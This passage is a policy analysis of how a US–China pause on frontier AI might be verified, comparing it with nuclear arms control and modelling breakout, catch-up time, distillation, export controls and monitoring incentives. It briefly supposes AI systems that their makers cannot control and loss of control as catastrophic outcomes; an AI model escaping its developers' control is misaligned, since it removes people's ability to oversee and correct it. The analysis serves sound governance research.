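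A compute limit can also miss dangerous progress. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on the lessons of arms control for AI, Daley (2026) points out that models can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer when they answer, with no new training run for inspectors to find. Daley supports monitoring large runs for early warning, but not as a measure of capability. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such agreements might end, Finke (2026) describes a general tension between accuracy and verifiability. Finke writes about when to relax a limit, but the tension applies equally to setting one. A compute limit is easier to verify than a limit on dangerous abilities, but less accurate.

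Defenders of a compute limit can answer that nuclear limits also involved political choices. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each government had decided how much uncertainty it would accept, and Daley recounts that neither figure came from a technical expert. The one-year target for Iran was a similar judgement about how long diplomacy takes. Governments could likewise agree on a cautious limit for AI without knowing exactly where the danger begins.

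However, *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* argues that a slowdown that comes too early, or stops at a low level of capability, can leave the world worse off than no slowdown. It may use up the political will for a pause and the leader's head start, and safety research done on weak models may not carry over to stronger ones. By this argument, a five-year slowdown near the dangerous level could reduce risk more than a ten-year slowdown far below it. But breakout time is also shortest near the dangerous level, so a government can't have both the best conditions for safety research and the longest warning.

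### The last stretch is short for uranium too

The case for a two-to-three-year target rests partly on a contrast with uranium. The proposal's author argues that every pound of enriched uranium takes the same work to make, and that having half of what a bomb needs doesn't speed up production of the rest. AI progress, however, accelerates because each model helps build the next.

The contrast holds for the amount of uranium but not for its enrichment. A second bomb's worth does take as much work as the first if both start from the same material. But nearly all the work of reaching weapons grade comes early, so the centrifuges that Iran could run under the deal would need more than 14 months to make a bomb's worth of 60% uranium and less than another week to enrich it to weapons grade. AI accelerates less sharply in Gan's model, taking 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale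 and 3 months for the second. Both processes speed up near the end, and in both a state can do most of the work without exceeding a badly chosen limit.

It is harder to predict how quickly breakout time will shrink for AI than for uranium. An inspector with a uranium sample and a count of centrifuges can calculate the time left. In AI, the researchers themselves get faster, by an amount nobody has measured over the range that matters. Part of the acceleration in Gan's model also comes from growing compute. With the number of chips fixed, the second half of the scale takes about 8 months out of 32. The proposal's wide margin is still sensible, but the best reason for it is uncertainty about how quickly breakout time shrinks. Breakout time also falls steeply as uranium is enriched, which the Iran deal addressed by capping enrichment at 3.67%.

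### Chips resemble centrifuges, and weights resemble the enriched stock

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares a chip to a centrifuge, because each is where the process happens, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The product is a trained model, which may be weak or strong, as uranium may be low-enriched or highly enriched. This is more careful than the comparison people often make, which treats chips as the uranium of AI.

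| Nuclear programme | Frontier AI | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | AI chip | Chips also run the AI systems that help to design better ones |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre | The same building serves ordinary customers and gives off no radiation |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Model weights | Anyone with the file can make more copies |
| Work needed for a bomb | Compute needed for a dangerous model | Better algorithms keep reducing it |
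| 25 kg of uranium-235 | Dangerous capability | It has no agreed unit |
| A state without a bomb | Two states at or near the frontier | Both already have the chips and the models |

Chips that have trained one model can run it or train another, and centrifuges are reusable too. The Iran deal handled this by limiting how many centrifuges Iran could run, which partly answers the common objection that fissile material is used up while chips are not. A stronger objection is that a trained model can write code and run experiments for its successor, whereas enriched uranium does not improve the centrifuge that made it. A limit on AI therefore has to cover using existing models for research as well as training new ones.

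Nuclear technology also becomes more efficient. Iran's later centrifuges each did more work, so a bomb required fewer machines but the same amount of separative work. Algorithmic progress reduces the work itself, sometimes suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. They argue that a pause therefore has to restrict research as well as chips. A sudden advance might weaken an agreement without the warning that steady improvement would give.

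The nuclear comparison is hardest to repair when it comes to model weights. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing them. Information about weapon design has seldom been enough for states or terrorists, because they still had to make the fissile material. Someone who downloads a model's weights skips the expensive step of training it, so each release raises the minimum capability available to everyone, and no agreement can lower it again. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments should act before dangerous weights become widely available. Older open models don't undermine that plan as long as they are too weak to be dangerous.

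Stored weights also play the same role as Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, since they preserve months of work in a form that a defector can build on at once. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium as it was diluted or shipped abroad, but witnesses who watched an AI company delete its copy of a model could not establish that no other copy survived. The breakout-time proposal relies on deletion to restore a safe distance from breakout, so it requires more confidence that no copies remain than the IAEA has had about Iran's missing uranium since the country was bombed.

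A surviving copy of the weights helps a defector only if the defector also has enough chips to run and improve the model, so limits on chips still slow it down. Old weights also lose some of their value as permitted models improve, if the pause allows any improvement. A company that kept serving a supposedly deleted model to customers would expose itself. But none of this would reveal a government laboratory that kept a copy for its own researchers, which is the most serious concern for an agreement between the United States and China.

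### Two powers that already have the material

The Iran deal bound one state that had no bomb, and much stronger states stood ready to enforce it. An AI pause would bind the United States and China, which both already have frontier laboratories and large numbers of chips. Each would inspect the other while being inspected itself. Sanctions could still hurt a country that broke the pause, but the other country's most direct response would be to resume its own development.

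The proposal's author thinks China would be an easier partner than Iran, whose relations with Washington have been far worse, and attributes the collapse of the 2015 deal to politics instead of to its design. But politics could also undo an agreement with China. The United States left the 2015 deal, and no higher authority could hold either of two leading powers to a new one. A limit can also fail if it favors one side. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, describes the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. One of the reviewed works attributes the Soviet refusal to a belief that the plan would lock in American dominance. Deleting GPT-6 and Fable would raise the opposite difficulty, because all the models on the list are American and Washington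 would be giving up the most.

Breakout also means something different when the danger is being overtaken. A first Iranian bomb would have been a serious threat, but it would not have removed the American nuclear arsenal or its power to deter an attack. Daley argues that some arms-control treaties were possible because both sides accepted parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race that might give one country a lasting monopoly would offer no such basis. Both governments gain from warning each other if a small lead soon disappears, but if the lead can become permanent, the leader has a reason to refuse monitoring that the trailing government may welcome.

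Nobody knows which of these worlds is real, so anyone modeling AI breakout has to assume an answer. Gan treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the level at which the leader stopped. In one simulated case, a follower that starts six months behind cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause, and the leader never responds. The follower passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the top of the capability scale first, after nearly 40 months. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace. The follower gains from the breakout only if it can use its temporary lead, for instance in a military crisis, before the leader overtakes it.

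Relative position matters less for dangers that threaten everyone. An AI system that helps someone start a pandemic, or that its makers can't control, is dangerous whether its developer ranks first or third. The breakout-time proposal includes these absolute dangers, so its target resembles the nuclear one more closely than a target based on relative power would. A government worried about China's military position would also need to estimate how long a rival would take to gain a usable lead. Cutting both countries' chips and models equally could lengthen the time to the absolute dangers but barely change the time to a usable lead.

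### What carries over

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where it fails, because nuclear history offers concepts for describing rivalry, warnings about what does not work, and examples of ambitious plans that governments once took seriously. Some practical methods of nuclear control also carry over to AI, including supply-chain controls. According to Sastry and colleagues, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. It builds about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and relies on the German company Zeiss for their optics. Governments could monitor such a small trade more easily than the trade in centrifuge parts.

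Controlling new chips does not deal with existing ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips might make breakout time too short. They estimate that if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. They prefer to keep the chips and monitor them so that people can keep using today's AI. They are betting that inspectors and willing enforcers can make up for a large loss of breakout time.

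Physical size helps with monitoring too. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips and large amounts of electricity, usually in one place, so a big data centre is as hard to overlook as an enrichment plant. However, Sastry and colleagues note that chips are harder to detect in transit than nuclear material. Border posts can detect radiation from nuclear material, and inspectors can match it to uranium or plutonium. Chips have no comparable signature, so AI inspectors would depend more on serial numbers, sales records and visits.

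The part of the nuclear comparison that applies best to AI is the idea of setting a limit by the time needed to respond. Gan points to a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START that separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Finke applies similar reasoning to the notice a state should give before it withdraws from an AI agreement. In Finke's scenario, a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice, which would free the members to resume by the time the new site opens. The notice would have to shrink if construction got faster. In other respects, the recommendation is easier to defend than a two-to-three-year breakout time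 because it is based on how long data centres have actually taken to build.

The response also has to come before training ends, after which anyone can copy the model, just as a nuclear programme is easiest to stop while the uranium is still in a known plant. Daley warns that finding a forbidden run after its developer has copied the model provides "information, not a warning", and recommends checks during training. Scher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, because once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, governments must control every computer able to run it, which takes far more intrusive inspections than watching the few sites able to train it.

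## How long a state that pauses alone stays ahead

The safety of a state that pauses alone depends mainly on how long a rival would take to catch up. For the United States, estimating that time starts with how far Chinese models trail American ones. Recent estimates of the lag are mostly between four and nine months, though a few comparisons show almost no gap.

### How far behind Chinese models are

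The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American models have led the index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, lagged closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found the same lag for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

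In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI ran nine tests in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. Two of the tests used questions that developers are unlikely to have trained on, which may be why CAISI found a longer lag than groups that rely more on public tests.

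How long the lead lasts also depends on the skill. Britain's AI Security Institute matches each open-weight model with a closed one that performs about as well, then counts the months between their releases. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, performs about as well on short cybersecurity tasks as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it gets only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. It warns that the narrower gap does not show whether open models will soon match the large jump that two American models made in April.

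Estimates of the lag also differ in how they convert scores into months. Companies release models at intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two earlier leaders. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to handle this. An analyst can count from the weaker leader's release, which overstates the lag, count from the stronger one's, which understates it, or fit a smooth line through all the leaders' scores. For example, open-weight models were eight points behind on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. On that trend, eight points equal nearly seven months, but comparing release dates gives four, probably because the leaders had just improved unusually fast.

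A small difference in scores can represent many months of work, especially on tests where every leading model does well. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, and Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). CAISI published its estimate of eight months within weeks of Stanford's figure.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, shows how far measures of a lead can diverge. It beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on a general text leaderboard, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might be gone. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts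 to exploit flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times. For a government planning a pause, performance on dangerous tasks and on AI research matters more than the user preferences measured by the leaderboard.

None of these comparisons covers models that companies have not released. Laboratories often use a new model for their own research before they sell it. One of the rules in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would probably reverse that order. If American companies held models back for three months and Chinese companies for one, the real lead would be two months longer than the public one. A rival also cannot distil a model it cannot query, although it might steal the weights.

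The lag may soon grow. In late November, Ahmed (2026) estimated in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, as Washington tightens its chip rules and American companies obstruct distillation.

### Why a pause can last longer than the lead

These figures all estimate the raw lead, the number of months since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time can be longer, because a follower that copies the leader has less left to copy as it gets closer.

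Gan describes the process with two quantities. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a. Diffusion closes a share of whatever gap remains, δ. If the leader stops when the gap is G, the gap at first shrinks at a speed of a + δG, and later more slowly. It reaches zero after:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

The ratio u compares what the follower gains from diffusion with what it gains from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, the raw lead was G / (a + δG). Dividing one by the other gives:

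T* / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

Suppose the raw lead is six months and u is 3.9, so that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. The ratio is 4.9 × 1.589 / 3.9, or almost exactly 2, so the leader can stop for 12 months. At first the follower closes a sixth of the original gap per month. After six months, when it would have caught up at its original speed, 31% of the gap remains. After nine months 12% remains, and by the end the follower is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

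If the follower had reached the same pace through its own research alone, it would never have slowed down, and the leader would have stayed ahead for just six months. Gan's fuller model, which adds growing compute and AI systems that speed up research, gives similar results. In each row of the table, the follower starts six months behind.

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Its own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
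|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months |
| None | 100% | 4.4 months |

Given the same lead, a state that pauses alone will stay ahead longer if its rival depends on copying than if the rival has strong research of its own, because a rival that copies will struggle once the leader stops producing anything new. American officials, however, usually treat Chinese copying as a reason not to slow down.

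The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, which had offered both as judgments in a worked example, and then calculated that diffusion would have to be 81% for a rival six months behind to need 12 months to catch up. The formula also leaves out theft of the leader's weights, which would let a rival close the gap in a day, however much of its earlier progress had come from diffusion.

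### How much of China's progress is copied

Nobody has directly measured how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from copying American models, but there is strong evidence that they copy a great deal. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. The documents show that the practice is widespread, but not how many months of progress it has supplied. Anthropic said in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026), but it competes with those rivals and was arguing for tighter export controls.

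Better evidence comes from a delay at Z.AI. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but missed the date partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If restricting distillation alone can delay a leading laboratory's main product, diffusion probably matters a good deal, since it also includes published research, leaks and hiring, which the safeguards leave open.

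Kimi K3's uneven results may support the same conclusion. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse on cyber exploits. A model trained largely on another model's answers could converse fluently but fail at long tasks that those answers seldom cover. But a laboratory that spent less effort on cybersecurity would produce the same pattern.

Chinese companies also do substantial work of their own. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 the same week its delay became public. The company built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese processors, and Fortune (2026) reports that the model matched OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February. Training on domestic chips takes engineering skill, but it is weak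 evidence of where the training data came from.

Estimates of compute also make Gan's 81% look high. In Gan's main case, the follower's own research is only as fast as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that China had about 20% as much compute as America. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with 20% of the leader's compute, used equally well, would do research at 45% of the leader's speed. By the table above, it would catch up in about seven and a half months.

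That figure could fall further, because a single project's compute matters more than a country's total. The US and China both spread their chips across many companies. When the AI Futures Project made its estimate, OpenAI had only 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek had barely 1%. An American pause would give China a strong reason to pool its chips in one project, so Chinese research might speed up while the US was relying on it to stay slow.

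For a six-month lead, it therefore seems safer to plan on seven to nine months than on 12. The assumed lead matters as much. A government that assumed a four-month lead and no diffusion would expect to stay ahead for four months, while one that used CAISI's eight months and Gan's 80% would expect 16. Either would have to subtract the time it needs to restart.

### A leader that slows down instead of stopping

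A leader can also slow down instead of pausing. If it still advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, the follower never overtakes it, because diffusion helps the follower only while it is behind. If the leader advances more slowly than that, it eventually loses its lead unless it reaches the end of the race first.

In the example with a six-month lead and u of 3.9, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's original speed. A leader that slowed to a fifth of its original speed would stay barely in front. If it slowed to half, its lead would shrink and level off at 37% of the original size. It would stay in first place, but its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to less than seven, leaving it much less time to react if it later decided to stop altogether.

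Gan translates the threshold into a share of compute, assuming that a laboratory at full speed uses half its compute to make models more capable. To stay ahead until it reaches the top of the capability scale, the leader must keep at least 0.85% of its compute on that work. This small share is enough because Gan assumes the follower's research is very weak, and because under the square-root rule a laboratory that keeps 1.7% of its full-speed capability compute still moves at 13% of full speed. If the leader puts 0.5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

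The 0.85% is a bare minimum. At that level the leader takes 47 months to finish, compared with 18 at full speed, and the follower catches up just as it finishes. The minimum rises quickly if the follower is stronger than Gan assumes. Against a rival with a fifth of the leader's compute, used equally well, the same formula gives a minimum of about 10%.

### Lengthening the lead before a pause

Some supporters of restraint want to widen the lead first. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that a longer lead over China would buy time to manage the risks and give Washington more leverage in negotiations. The usual tools are export controls, which limit the follower's own research, and algorithmic security, which limits diffusion by protecting weights and research secrets and restricting access to models.

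When catch-up time is twice the raw lead, small cuts to the follower's own research and to diffusion have about the same effect. A 10% cut to either adds 0.6 months to a 12-month catch-up time. Gan also simulates larger changes and estimates how they would affect the risk of catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI in either country. The last column assumes that the leader pauses for as long as it safely can and moves its capability researchers' compute to safety research.

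| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Longest safe pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 13.4 months | 24% |
| Speed of its own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 months | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 15.2 months | 18% |

Reducing diffusion lengthens the pause because the follower can copy less and so slows down. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a follower relying on diffusion is safer, because that finding compared followers moving at the same speed. If the follower responded by investing more in its own research, the pause would lengthen by less.

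All these gains are modest. Even halving diffusion, which would take remarkable security, adds only three months. But Gan assumes the same starting gap in every case. Controls that had already been working for a year would also have widened that gap, so governments would gain more from them by acting well before a pause.

Export controls could matter more than the table suggests, because they can change the follower's compute by much more than a quarter. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026. Unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would shrink that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. If those ratios held for all the compute the two countries' leading projects use, then under Gan's model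 the follower would catch up in roughly 10 to 12 months without exports and five to eight with them. New chips are only part of each country's stock, so the true difference is probably smaller.

The newest control covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Since 19 November, the US government has required licences for large-scale Chinese access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to sources quoted by The Business Times. If the loss halved the pace of the follower's own research but did not affect diffusion, the 12-month catch-up time in the simple formula would rise to about 16 months. The estimate comes from people close to a company with reason to complain about the rule, and the rule is too recent for its effect to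 be clear.

Anthropic argues that America's lead in compute comes largely from export controls. One objection is that controls push China to build its own chips, as Meituan's claim suggests. IFP replies that Beijing will pursue self-sufficiency anyway, so American chips would add to Chinese compute instead of replacing domestic production. That seems right for the next year or two, when China cannot make nearly enough chips to meet its own demand. Over a decade the objection is stronger, and controls would then do less to protect a state that paused late.

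### When safety rules at home raise the risk abroad

The AI Futures Project has proposed several ways for the United States to slow its companies without waiting for China. The simplest is a temporary halt in which companies spend all their compute on serving customers. In Gan's simulation, such a halt lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 80% to 71% if it lasts 12 months, but the probability falls to 29% if the companies spend that time on safety research. The Project sees the simple halt as a stopgap until the government has measures that allow training to resume. It would like companies to do a minimum amount of safety research during a halt, but regulators would find it hard to distinguish this research from work that makes models more capable.

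Other rules are worse than having no rule. A risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the monthly danger below a fixed level. The ceiling that Gan tests lowers the leader's own probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored, but it raises the global probability from 80% to 97% when the follower races. Similarly, a rule that lets companies use only older models for AI research lowers the leader's own risk to 68% but raises the global risk to 87%.

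Both rules slow the leader most when its models are already very capable. The follower, which no rule restrains, then has time to almost catch up, and the world has two highly dangerous projects instead of one. A steadier limit avoids this. If the leader spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout, the global probability falls to 41%, and the follower would always need at least four and a half months to catch up if the leader halted.

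This directly contradicts the AI Futures Project, which prefers a risk ceiling because it slows development late, when mistakes are most dangerous and AI systems can contribute most to safety research. The two positions are closer than they look, because the AI Futures Project would set its ceiling at a level that keeps the United States ahead of China and relax it if China accelerated, whereas Gan tests a fixed ceiling. The project also concedes that spending more time at lower levels of capability may be better if companies cannot prevent theft and distillation.

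Much of Gan's result depends on what happens when the leader finishes first. The main version assumes that the danger from the follower then ends, for instance because the leader uses its AI to defend everyone. If the follower's project continues and remains dangerous, the probability of catastrophe is 99% both in a full-speed race and under the risk ceiling, and 97% under the older-models rule. Neither rule then raises the probability, but a 12-month pause with safety research lowers it only to 94%.

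These probabilities depend on the AI Futures Project's guess that a full-speed race by the leader alone would carry a 75% risk, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their size. In this version, making the follower safer reduces the risk most. If the follower did as much effective safety research as the leader does at full speed, the risk after a unilateral pause would fall from 94% to 62%. If it instead continued its own slower safety research but adopted half of the leader's safety advances, the risk would fall to 47%. A state that pauses alone therefore has good reason to share its safety research with its rival, if it can do so without also revealing methods that would help the rival catch up.

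## Whether a secret advance can be detected and answered in time

A mutual pause can last longer than the leader's lead, because neither state gains on the other while both comply. In Gan's simulation, a full-speed race carries an 80% probability of catastrophe. A one-year mutual pause with safety research lowers the probability to 27%, a two-year pause to 7% and a three-year pause to 2.3%. Most of this benefit disappears if the follower's project stays dangerous after the leader finishes, in which case a two-year pause leaves the probability at 79%.

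The danger is that one state advances in secret while the other waits. The waiting state keeps its position if:

detection delay + restart time < catch-up time

The response window is catch-up time minus restart time. If the follower needs 12 months to catch up and the leader needs two to restart, inspectors must find a secret advance within ten months. Gan has no separate term for the time ministers spend deciding, so a planner would have to add it to the detection and restart times. The condition does not apply if the pause will expire before the follower can catch up, because the leader then restarts on schedule and keeps its lead even if nobody notices the cheating.

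### The window shrinks while the gap stands still

During a pause, neither country's best models improve, so the gap between the leader and the follower stays the same. The time needed to close it still falls, because both countries keep adding chips. With compute doubling every six months, each country's research capacity doubles every year under Gan's square-root rule. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause can do its own research four times as fast as it could on the first day.

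Copying does not speed up with compute, so the effect is smaller. In the simple formula for catch-up time, quadrupling research speed lowers u, the ratio of copying to own research, from 3.9 to about 1 and shortens the catch-up time from 12 months to 5.1. Gan's fuller model gives a catch-up time of 12 months at the start, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

A detection standard that is good enough on the first day of a pause can therefore become useless later. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret project would protect the leader at the start. A year later, they would find the project more than a month after it had overtaken the leader. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time, or scheduling an earlier restart.

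How fast the window shrinks depends on how fast the supply of chips grows. Gan's doubling time matches a trend cited in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, but that trend describes the compute used to train frontier models, which can grow faster than the total stock. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year, apparently by value, compared with Gan's fourfold. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so computing power probably grew at a rate between the two. If it grew only 2.2-fold a year, research capacity would take about 21 months to double instead of 12. If governments stopped adding chips, the window would stop shrinking, and under Plan A they would at least control the supply jointly.

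### Would the honest state really restart?

Gan uses a game to test whether two governments would sign a pause and keep it when monitoring has a cost. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and if the follower refuses, both countries race. If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring and then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. If inspectors catch one country cheating within the response window, the other decides whether to restart development or keep waiting.

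Each country values its survival at 1 and strategic control, meaning the power to shape what follows, at 4. The two countries split control equally unless one breaks out and the other does not respond. Gan calculates each payoff by multiplying the value of what the country would hold by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, then subtracting what the country loses by developing AI or by waiting.

| Outcome for one country | What it holds if it survives | Chance of catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
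|---|---|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival never responds | 1 + 4 | 20% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 1 + 2 | 10% | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1 + 2 | 40% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not its rival pauses. Its payoff is 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

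The threat of a restart can change that choice only if the honest state would carry it out. Restarting recovers half of strategic control, worth 2, which the 40% risk of catastrophe reduces to 1.2. The state must also spend 0.6 more on development, and the higher risk to its own survival lowers its payoff by another 0.2. Restarting still leaves it 0.4 better off, so a cheat should expect it to restart.

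That result holds only if a race is dangerous, but not so dangerous that the leader would refuse to join it. Gan also runs the game with the simulation's risks, 80% for a race and 2.3% for a completed three-year pause. The leader would rather keep waiting than join a race that will probably end in catastrophe, and the follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race has become safe enough to make the leader's threat to race believable, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff by the leader alone carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the leader would be willing to restart from the first day, but avoiding a race benefits the two governments so little that they stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

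This is awkward for supporters of a pause, who usually argue for one by stressing how deadly a race would be. A government fully convinced by that argument might not restart. It could still make its threat to restart credible by preparing a safer way to do so, for example by using the pause to develop safeguards that it could apply at full speed.

### How much monitoring is enough

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if a secret project existed. The chance of catching the project within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat that gets away with it receives 3.2, and one that inspectors catch falls back to the 1.0 of a race. Cheating does not pay if:

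3.2 · e^(−mw) + 1.0 · (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

A cheat loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time and gains 0.7 if they don't, so cheating has no expected gain when the chance of escape is at most 1.5 / 2.2, or 68%. Inspectors therefore need only a 32% chance of finding a secret advance in time. The figure is this low because the potential loss is more than twice the potential gain.

Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

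m = ξ / w, where ξ = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383

The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. With a 12-month window, the monthly detection rate m must be at least 0.032, which means inspectors must take at most about 31 months on average to find a secret project. A shorter window requires a proportionally higher m.

There is also a limit to how much monitoring the two governments will accept. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race to each of them, and Gan sets the loss from monitoring at 27 times m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. The smallest m that deters a secret advance is 0.383 divided by the window in months, which reaches that limit when the window is 6.89 months. If restarting takes no time, the follower's window falls to that length at month 18.9, which is the last date at which the agreement can hold.

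| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperation after paying for it | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each government would lose 1.8 from monitoring to protect a gain of 1.5, so both would rather race. Cooperation isn't guaranteed before then either, because a government that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

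A 32% chance of detection may deter a government that weighs the stakes as Gan does, but it gives little protection against one that values control more highly, overrates its ability to hide a project, or can't control its own security services. If such a government cheats, it succeeds about two times in three. Cutting that to one time in ten would take six times as much monitoring from the first day, at a cost of 5.2 to each country. The most monitoring that both countries would accept gives only a 49% chance of detection at the start. An honest state that also wants protection if deterrence fails would therefore need monitoring to cost less than a third of the assumed amount.

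### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions one or two at a time. In all these cases the proposed pause lasts 36 months.

| Change from the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restart takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restart takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs half as much and restart takes two months | 25.4 |
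| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's progress, not 81% | 8.0 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% | 2.5 |
| Diffusion supplies none | Never |

Each month that laboratories need to restart shortens the agreement by about four months, because catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month for every month that passes. Each month a cabinet spends arguing over the evidence would shorten the agreement by the same amount.

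Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last more than a year longer. By month 31.8, the follower needs more time to catch up than remains in the 36-month pause, so cheating can no longer succeed before the scheduled restart. With the cheaper monitoring, the agreement still lasts until month 25.4 even if restarting takes two months.

The two countries can also make the agreement last longer by agreeing to do the same amount of safety research. In the simulation, this cuts the risk left after a three-year mutual pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's 10% risk, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to break out and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspectors would also have to check the safety work, but the agreement still gains time as long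 as this raises the price of monitoring by less than 27%.

The agreement is most fragile between rivals with similar resources, because growing compute helps a follower more if it relies on its own research. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, which is already too short a window for an agreement to start. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, so an agreement could at least begin.

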